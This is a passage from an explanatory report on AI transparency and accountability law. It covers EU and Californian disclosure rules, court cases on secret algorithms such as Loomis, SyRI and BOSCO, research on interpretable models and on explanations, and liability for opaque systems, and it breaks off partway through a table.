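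The Commission's template for the summary has providers list their main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the largest tenth of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A newspaper publisher could probably find out from the summary whether a provider had used its site, but a novelist with a small website probably could not. Neither could use the summary to find out which works the model had learned from.

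A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for details such as a model's design, training data and energy use. The completed form goes to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, but not automatically to the public. Providers of the most powerful models also commit to sending the AI Office a safety report on each one, and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to comply with the Act.

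In this arrangement, most of the information goes to one expert reader, the AI Office, which can demand more documents. Since August 2026, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This fixes the main weakness of the public registers, which nobody in particular was responsible for reading. But outsiders cannot see what the AI Office was given, so they will find it hard to tell if it does the job badly.

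California relies more on publicity. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer does not follow its own framework.

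SB 53 lets developers decide much of what they promise. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it can help with biological weapons, a journalist can ask which laboratory did the testing. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions leaves little to check. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vague ones. SB 53 partly offsets this by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers, since they can compare the published account with what happens inside the company.

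The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives some idea of how much AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
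|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The average rose by 21 points and then lost nearly all of the gain. Part of the fall came from a change in who was scored. BigCode, an open research project, dropped out, while xAI and Midjourney joined with the lowest scores. Among the nine companies in both of the last two editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49. IBM and Writer improved, but Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had also revised the indicators, so even these comparisons are not exact.

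In the 2025 edition, companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored below 35 despite releasing models for download. The scores provide little evidence about whether the new laws work, because the European duties had applied for only four months and SB 53 was not yet in force.

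### Readers who can force an answer

Defenders of disclosure can reply that an algorithm register needs only a few capable readers, such as journalists, lawyers and regulators, who pass on what they find to people with power. Similarly, hardly anybody reads company accounts, but a single analyst who does can bring down a fraudulent firm.

In Britain, for example, the government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use the recording standard, but only two records appeared on the register during most of that year. In November the *Guardian* reported on the lack of entries and asked Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for science and technology, about it. According to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*, he conceded that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". The government published a batch of records on 17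 December. By May 2025, according to Data in government, recent additions included 26 records from central government and its agencies and 10 from devolved and local bodies.

Every condition for accountability was met in this case. Reporters read the register, a national newspaper gave them the means to embarrass a minister, and the minister had to answer. The story may only have sped up publication, since his department said at the time that some records were due shortly. The government had also said that departments must fill the register, so the reporters could call an empty one a failure. A reporter looking at a New York employer's website could not have drawn the same conclusion.

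Members of the Dutch parliament also acted on gaps in their country's register. They passed a motion asking every ministry for a plan to register algorithms with a significant impact, in addition to the high-risk AI systems that ministries had already agreed to register. One of the replies, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), reports that organisations under the ministry had 19 algorithms in the register.

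In both countries, though, the government had to answer for failing to publish, not for anything a published entry revealed about an algorithm. Litigants have learned more about the algorithms themselves, but not from published entries. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam had a legal right to ask about the company's systems, and a court ordered Uber to tell them. The regulator that later fined Uber was acting on complaints from drivers.

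Disclosure may also do some good before anyone reads it. Nieuwenhuizen found signs that registration could discipline organisations, because an official filling in an entry has to ask what legal basis a system has and how the organisation manages its risks. She calls the Dutch register "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". The evidence for this effect comes from interviews, and nobody has yet measured how often filling in an entry leads an official to switch a system off.

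## Can secrecy override the duty to disclose or explain?

Organisations sometimes leave information out of registers and explanations because they want to keep it secret. They may say that disclosure would expose a trade secret, reveal other people's data, help attackers or teach people to cheat. Each of these reasons can justify withholding some information from some people, but rarely justifies withholding all of it from everyone.

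### Trade secrets, privacy and security

*Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* sets out the three conditions information must meet to be a trade secret under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A credit agency's formula can easily qualify, since a rival could use it to copy years of work. The case for secrecy is weaker if the person asking has no commercial use for the formula and will promise to keep it confidential. It is weaker still if she only wants to know which of her own data counted, because nobody could build a competing score from that. In the Austrian phone contract case, the Court of Justice left an authority or court, not the company, to weigh such a claim of secrecy.

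Other people's privacy is a good reason to withhold records about them, but a poor reason to withhold the rules a program applies. Deep networks blur this distinction because their weights can store parts of the records they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. A hospital that refuses to publish weights trained on patients' files therefore has a real privacy argument, even if nobody has asked for the files.

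Security is a sound reason for secrecy when the owner can identify a specific danger, such as a password in the code or an unrepaired flaw. A general claim that disclosure helps attackers is too broad, because it could be made about any program. The claim is stronger for a neural network's weights than for most code. Anyone who has the weights has a working copy of the model, and can calculate which small changes to an input will change the output most to design inputs that fool it.

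### Would people game a rule they knew?

People could cheat by faking some inputs, but others change only if a person's situation improves.

| Input | What someone who knows the rule can do | Does the underlying fact change? | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low water use, as a sign that nobody lives at a benefit claimant's address | Leave a tap running | No | Strong |
| Income stated on a loan application | Exaggerate it | No, but a payslip exposes the lie | Weak if the lender checks |
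| Debt | Pay it off | Yes | Very weak |
| Past convictions | Nothing | No | None |

A bank should be pleased if an applicant reads its rules and pays off her debt, because she is more likely to repay a new loan. But if she borrows from her brother to pay off the bank the day before applying, she looks safer while owing as much as before. The bank then needs a better way to measure debt rather than a secret rule, because secrecy would also keep honest applicants from improving their finances.

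Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), propose a similar test. They ask how closely an input is tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to a wrong decision. They conclude that people can game a system in fewer situations than its owners usually suggest. This is convincing for credit and sentencing, but less so for fraud detection, where organised fraudsters can try repeatedly and share what works. Even there, an agency could publish its error rates and the kinds of data it uses while keeping the exact warning signs secret.

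### Loomis: checking the answers but not the formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the tool's developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, as due process requires. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected the comparison because Loomis had received the same COMPAS report as the judge. He could check its list of 21 questions and answers, one of which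 recorded 12 earlier arrests, and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

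- the company has kept its method secret
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change

This reasoning protects a defendant against a wrong answer on the form but not against a mistake in the formula. It does little to help him that the judge doesn't know the formula either. A judge who is warned about the secrecy knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

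Fear that defendants might game COMPAS would have been a poor reason to keep its workings secret. It relies largely on criminal history, which defendants cannot change by learning how much it counts. They might lie about their drug use or their friends, but they could probably guess without disclosure that those answers matter.

### Houston: keep the secret but stop using the score

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view the following year. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program from the software company SAS that compared their students' progress in tests with the state average. The district used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its equations and code secret, so teachers could not verify their scores.

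In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of a secret SAS algorithm to score them. The judge rejected their claims that the system was irrational and denied them equal protection. But he let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and could lose their jobs by mistake. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets protected. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

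Complexity was also part of the problem. The teachers' expert had seen much more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The scores depended on one another, so correcting one would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which would have changed other teachers' scores.

### SyRI: a secret kept from the judges

The Dutch state's SyRI system linked records from different public bodies, on subjects such as work, tax, benefits and housing, to identify people to investigate for fraud. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, on the grounds that people might change their behaviour to game the system. It also had no duty to tell individuals that the system had flagged them.

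In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that interest and the intrusion into people's lives, partly because outsiders could not see or verify how the system worked. The claimants suspected that SyRI used deep learning. The state denied this, but had not given the court enough information to check.

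The fear that benefit claimants would game the system may well justify hiding fraud indicators from them, but not from judges, who could have examined the indicators in private. The state lost partly because it had not given the court enough information to confirm even what kind of system it was judging.

### BOSCO: opening the code

BOSCO is a program that determines whether Spanish households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. A supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, with no reasons given for a red one. The supplier must follow the result. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, received complaints from people the program had refused. One was a retired widow who qualified regardless of her income, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by FSFE, a group that campaigns for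 free software.

Civio asked for the program's specification, test results and source code in 2018. It eventually received a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases, but not the code. The lower courts upheld the refusal, accepting expert reports that attackers could use the code to reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was disabled or had suffered domestic violence. According to Civio (2025), one report suggested that someone could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

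Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, overruled them in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It weighed three of the four interests:

- **Intellectual property.** Copyright did protect the code, but its purpose is mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs. That matters much less when the state has written a program to carry out a public duty. The government could limit any harm by making Civio promise not to distribute the code or use it for other purposes.
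- **Security.** The experts had described a risk that comes with disclosing any source code. If that were enough, nobody could ever obtain a public program's code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.
- **Privacy.** The code contained no applicants' personal data, although the court did consider the risk that an attacker might use it to reach such data.

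Against the case for secrecy, the court weighed the public's interest in checking a program that decides whether vulnerable people get help. An error in BOSCO would recur in every similar application, and no independent authority supervised such programs. The description Civio had received was not enough because it covered what the program should do, and only the code would show whether the program followed the regulations.

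Civio says the ruling applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. The court was more cautious, writing that transparency "may" sometimes require access to source code and that courts must weigh the interests in each case. A company that wrote the program at its own expense would have a stronger claim to secrecy. FSFE also points to a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates, though much less was at stake for individuals in that case.

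Civio won the case but still had not received the code at the end of 2025. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that the group was preparing to use the judgment to request information about other algorithms, including some used in social security and public employment services.

All four cases were mainly about secrecy, although complexity added to the teachers' difficulties in Houston. None of the courts found that it was dealing with a deep network. Disclosure was suitable for BOSCO because a programmer could compare its instructions with the regulations. If the ministry had trained a deep network on past decisions, a reader could not have learned from the code or the weights how it treated widows. To find out, Civio would have needed to submit test applications, including one from a widow with a high income.

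### Trade secrets in criminal trials

Developers also invoke trade secrets when their software helps to prove guilt, for example by estimating how likely a sample is to contain the defendant's DNA. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege, a rule that would let a developer withhold relevant evidence from the defence. She calls such a privilege harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary.

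Trade secret law is meant to stop businesses from taking unfair advantage of each other, and a defendant who wants to test the evidence against him is not a competitor. A trade secret privilege can also require him to show why he needs the code before he has seen it, which is hard if the error is in the code. Wexler argues that courts developed the privilege in civil disputes and began extending it to criminal cases only recently. Courts do not need the privilege, because they can already reject irrelevant or oppressive requests and order the defence to keep what it sees confidential.

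The best argument for keeping code secret is that a leak cannot be undone. An expert who works for the defence today may advise a rival next year, and the developer might never be able to prove that the expert passed anything on. If this risk leads developers to stop selling to crime laboratories, courts lose tools that can also clear innocent people. Developers also argue that reading code is a poor way to judge accuracy, and that a laboratory can instead run the program on samples whose contents it already knows.

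Such tests are valuable, but they may miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its DNA program. The expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some data from the calculations. The laboratory stood by the program, but the defence could not have raised the issue without the code. Wexler has the better argument here. The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep code from competitors and to choose experts carefully, but it does not justify keeping code from the accused.

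### Letting some people see the secret

A judge can inspect the material in private without showing it to the other side. This is a good way to check whether something is really a trade secret, or whether a company has described its scorecard honestly. But the judge may miss errors that an opponent would have found, and she will probably need an independent expert. If the secret is the weights of a deep network, she would learn almost nothing by looking at them and would need the expert to run the network and report the results.

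Under a protective order, the other side's expert can examine the secret but must keep it confidential. How useful this is depends heavily on the terms. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required access to the code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, under such an order. The developer had offered to let an expert read the code if he took only handwritten notes and accepted liability of $1 million for a leak. At ten lines an hour, reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines would have taken him eight and a half years of full-time work.

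For a deep network, the order should let the expert run the disputed case, change the inputs and suppress internal features. He could do this on the company's computers without copying the weights, and might then prove that the applicant's sex changed the result. Confidentiality also harms people outside the case. The public learned the details of the New York expert's findings only after the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the protective order in 2017. A better order would keep the code secret but allow the expert to publish any faults he finds.

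Tiered access gives different people different amounts of information. The EU's AI Act will let authorities demand a high-risk system's source code if other checks have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess compliance. Where the Act requires an outside body to certify a system, that body can examine the trained model and its parameters under similar conditions.

Of these approaches, this one suits deep networks best, because few people need to see the weights. The public could see error rates, and a refused applicant could see her own data and test a few changes to it. A regulator could run the whole model. But this approach depends on the regulator's skill, as New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed.

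All these arrangements require an outsider to know what to ask for. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* points out that companies can hide how they manage a system's risks as well as how the system works. An employee may know that the company found a problem and ignored it. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers, partly because she thinks legislators have been reluctant to act. Her examples include Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles.

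Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not give the same protection to someone who takes the secret to a newspaper. The EU's general whistleblower protection rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

A whistleblower would achieve little by leaking a deep network's weights, and could expose personal data or help attackers. An internal email showing that managers knew the network marked women down would be far more useful, and any court could understand it. But employees can report only what somebody at the company has found out, and perhaps nobody there knows why the network refused a particular applicant.

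## Do demands for explanation work against transparency and accuracy?

A company that wants to keep its model secret can offer to explain the model's decisions instead. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that this substitution has changed what people mean by transparency. In the older sense, which they call a logic of disclosure, outsiders see the thing itself, such as the minutes of a meeting or the data behind a decision. In the newer sense, a logic of communication, whoever holds the information describes it but withholds the original. The European Central Bank, for example, wrote in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, while resisting access to the raw material. Such a description may be honest and easier to read than the documents, but outsiders cannot check it.

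In their view, post-hoc explanations bring the same exchange to AI. A provider builds a second model to explain the first, decides what the explanation will show and keeps the first model closed. Demands to open the first model then look excessive, because the provider has already supplied something called transparency.

Busuioc and colleagues value journalists and researchers as "fire alarms" that alert parliaments, courts and regulators. The dispute over COMPAS shows how secrecy hampers them. Reporters at ProPublica did not have the formula, which would have shown whether COMPAS used race, so they built their own approximation of the tool and concluded that it depended on race. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS might not use race, and that the reporters could have reached their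 conclusion merely because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

### How the argument fares against the final AI Act

The draft of the EU's AI Act that Busuioc and colleagues discussed placed most duties on providers. Providers had to give information to the organisations using their systems, but the people those systems assessed could not demand information or complain to the regulator. Only providers had to register systems in the EU's public database, so it would not have shown citizens which authorities used each system.

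The final Act closes several of these gaps. Article 85 lets people complain to the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a public authority must register itself, the system it uses and the purpose, and must not use an unregistered system, with exceptions for some critical infrastructure. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public cannot see.

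AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 was also missing from the Commission's proposal and was added during negotiations. BEUC, a European consumer group that had called for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 entitles people to an account from the deployer, which they have no way of comparing with the system. Legislators responded to a complaint about missing disclosure partly by requiring deployers to communicate more.

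Article 13 still contains the wording that Busuioc and colleagues criticised most, which requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They warned that a provider could meet this standard with instructions and statistics while revealing little about how the system works. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, already recommends explainability techniques as a way to help comply. The wording still allows what Busuioc and colleagues warned about, but this doesn't prove that providers will disclose less. The duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

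Regulators will get more, because Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data where they need it, and, as a last resort, to its source code. They must keep what they obtain confidential, which limits what they can pass on to a parliament or a newspaper. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it poses no significant risk. It must document that judgement and register the system, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, reduced the information it must register.

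The criticism therefore still holds for private providers but has lost much of its force for public authorities. For deep networks, being able to run the model and see its training data and test results is more worth fighting for than access to the weights. Explanation displaces disclosure only when a law accepts it in place of access. In CK's case, the Court of Justice required the company to give her an intelligible explanation and to submit any material it considered secret to an authority or court.

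### Is an interpretable model less accurate?

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and the reader cannot tell which those are. This is a good argument against approximating one model with another, but it does not apply to every explanation. For example, the statement that the refused applicant would have succeeded if she had owed €6,667 less is exactly true of the two-unit network, although it leaves a lot out.

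Many people assume that readable models must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or income. One of her examples is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
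3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which by Rudin's count uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises:

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

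The list's first rule explicitly treats men and women differently, which many people would find objectionable. Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his sex. A defendant judged by this list would know how it used their sex, and could ask the court to reject the rule. Rudin treats sex as an optional input.

However, COMPAS is a weak opponent. Rudin herself says that it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison shows that a *secret* model had no advantage, not that a rule list can match a deep network. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box approaches. An additive model gives each input its own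 curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(length of employment) + …

Anyone can draw the curves and see what each input contributed. The two-unit network does not fit this form because the effect of extra income depends on how much the applicant owes. However, developers can add terms for a few pairs of inputs.

Rudin suspects that such models exist in many fields. Limited data usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a simple model, but they may not find one, and the search can be computationally hard.

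Later tests on tabular data mostly support her. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Nick Erickson and colleagues released the same year, supports her less. Its best results came from combinations of many models and from networks pretrained on large numbers of other tables, which did especially well on small datasets. People can't interpret either kind directly. The difference in accuracy may be small for a particular lender, but a lender that wants the last fraction of a percentage point will often get it from an opaque model.

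Images and language are harder because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. For images, Rudin's colleagues built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a deep network still learns what counts as a resemblance. In experiments published in 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a gap between the similarities such networks computed and those people saw. For language, nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

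### What would a legal requirement cost?

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Because it is difficult to prove that no such model exists, the rule's effect would depend heavily on how thorough a search courts expected. Rudin's weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

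For credit, benefits and other decisions based on tabular data, the cost of requiring explainable models would be mainly financial. Companies would have to pay analysts with the right skills, and vendors would lose income from secret formulas. Some decisions may also become less accurate. If a lender with 200,000 applications a year switched to a model whose accuracy was half a percentage point lower, it would make 1,000 more mistakes a year. It might make up for some of them, because applicants and staff can spot errors in a model they can read.

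In medical imaging, the effect of requiring explanations would depend on how the rule was worded. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, radiologists supported by a deep learning system found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. A rule that always required interpretable models would lose that gain unless somebody built one that was as good, whereas Rudin's ban would preserve it because the ban applies only when an equally good alternative exists.

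A flat requirement for explanation would in effect ban the use of large language models to make decisions. Employers could soften the effect by having a language model extract years of experience and qualifications from each CV, letting applicants correct the entries, and using a published scorecard to rank applicants. Nobody could explain how the model read the CV, but anyone could compare its entries with the document. The employer would lose any useful information that the entries did not capture.

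The reporting duty is the better place to start because it would show regulators the benefits of opacity in a particular field before they forbid it. It also fits *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which recommends weighing the engineering effort and any lost accuracy against how useful an explanation would be in the relevant legal context.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

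Article 13 rests on an assumption that people who can interpret a system's output will use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or also the amount it added or subtracted for each input. The predictions for each apartment were essentially the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

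In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who used the eight-input black box. The two-input model badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

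The result recurred in the second experiment, which had 750 participants and lower prices, and in the fourth, which had 800 participants. The test statistics imply a modest effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second and fourth. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It also disappeared in the fourth among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

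The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a loan officer who uses the same model every day might do better. The researchers point out that they could design the trap only because they could read the model and see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A readable model may therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses more than it helps someone with many cases to decide.

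Later experiments used other kinds of explanation, with similar results:

- **Clinicians.** Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Adding images that highlighted what had influenced the model recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.
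- **Users of language models.** In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to this result.

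Explanations help under some conditions. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. This fits Kim's result, because a reader can open a source and see whether it supports the answer. The reasons given for a typical credit decision are harder to check. A loan officer who is told that debt counted heavily can confirm the amount of the debt, but not whether it deserved that weight.

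An organisation that relies on staff to catch errors should therefore test whether its explanations help them do so. The apartment experiments suggest two inexpensive changes. Staff could record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and the software could flag cases unlike those in the model's training data.

### A complete account or an intelligible one

In the apartment experiments, the participants who received the most information, all eight inputs and their weights, were the worst at predicting the model's output. Lawmakers have responded to this kind of problem by asking for less information. According to the commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the Court of Justice did not accept a description of every step as an explanation.

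A short explanation can be accurate and still omit most of the reasons for a decision. Suppose an applicant's score is 50 points too low for a loan. Four factors lowered it by 5 points each, and 60 others lowered it by half a point each. A letter naming the four largest factors would satisfy most readers, but those four account for only 20 of the 50 points. If she fixed all four, the bank would still refuse her. A letter listing all 64 would be complete, but probably too long for her to finish.

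Tiered access would reduce the difficulty. The letter could name the four factors and state that they account for 40% of the shortfall, while an authority or her expert could obtain the full list. This works if each factor has a definite number of points. In a deep network, even the full list would depend on the baseline the bank chose, and the expert would need to run the model. With a five-item scorecard, the full explanation is short enough to include in the letter, which is a better argument for simple models than any claim about their accuracy.

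| Pair | How they conflict | Can good design remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | A provider offers an account of its model instead of access to it | Yes, if the law requires an explanation for the person and access for those who can test it |
| Transparency and accountability | An organisation treats publication as a sufficient answer, or confidentiality keeps one forum from informing another | Largely, if a named body must examine the material, can impose consequences and may publish its findings |
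| Explainability and accountability | The party that has to answer selects the explanation, and a plausible reason makes reviewers less careful | Partly, if the forum sets the questions and reviewers judge the case before seeing the output |
| Explainability and accuracy | A model that people can read may make more mistakes | Often for tables, sometimes for images, not yet for language |
| Completeness and intelligibility | A full account is too long to use, and a short one leaves out much of the cause | Yes for a short scorecard; only partly for a deep network |

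## Who is liable when no one can say why a system acted?

When no one can explain why a system injured someone, that person can miss out on compensation, because in most lawsuits the injured person has to prove what went wrong. Suppose a woman with diabetes has an insulin pump that uses a neural network to set her doses. One night it gives her far too much insulin, her blood sugar collapses, and she has a seizure and breaks her wrist. The pump's log records the dose, but the manufacturer, the software company that supplied the network and the clinic that set up the pump all say they don't know why the network set that dose.

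How much this matters depends on what she has to prove. Crimes, fraud and some kinds of discrimination require intent, meaning that somebody wanted the result or knew it would follow. Negligence requires fault, meaning a lack of reasonable care, and harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Fault concerns what people did, so she might prove it without understanding the network, by showing that the manufacturer never tested it on sleeping patients. Causation is harder to prove, because although a doctor can link the dose to the seizure, she must also show that the missing test led to the dose, which depends on how the network works.

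### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opaque models would defeat these tests. Suppose a firm tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to move prices by placing orders and then cancelling them. Liability under American commodities law depends on whether a person consciously aimed to influence prices. The firm wanted only profit, and nothing in the program's design shows a plan to manipulate the market.

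Intent can also decide whether a case gets started. Under the US Constitution, people who claim that a neutral-looking government policy disadvantages their race must show that the government meant to discriminate, and an agency that followed an opaque model may have had no such intent. Bathaee reasons that a reasonable person cannot foresee a network's behaviour if even its creator cannot predict it.

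Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, which nobody can analyse even afterwards, from weak ones, which an expert can probe to rank roughly the inputs that mattered. Few deep networks are strong black boxes if an expert can run them. In one of his examples, an investor's AI bought shares in a company that had lied about its research. To sue, the investor must show reliance on the lie. An expert could give the model the same data without the false information and see whether it still bought the shares. As Bathaee points out, this requires a copy of the model as it was at the time, and much of the difficulty he describes comes from failing to keep one.

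Bathaee rejects transparency standards because they might in effect ban the most capable models. He also rejects strict liability, which is supposed to make companies take precautions and buy insurance. He doubts they can do either for harm they cannot predict, and fears that the risk would keep small firms out of the market. His argument about insurance is weak for products that sell in large numbers. An insurer needs to know how often pumps overdose people, not why, and a manufacturer with 100,000 pumps in use can collect that figure. The argument is stronger for a system with no track record.

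His own proposal makes liability depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

| | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Was it reasonable to rely on a model that nobody could follow? |
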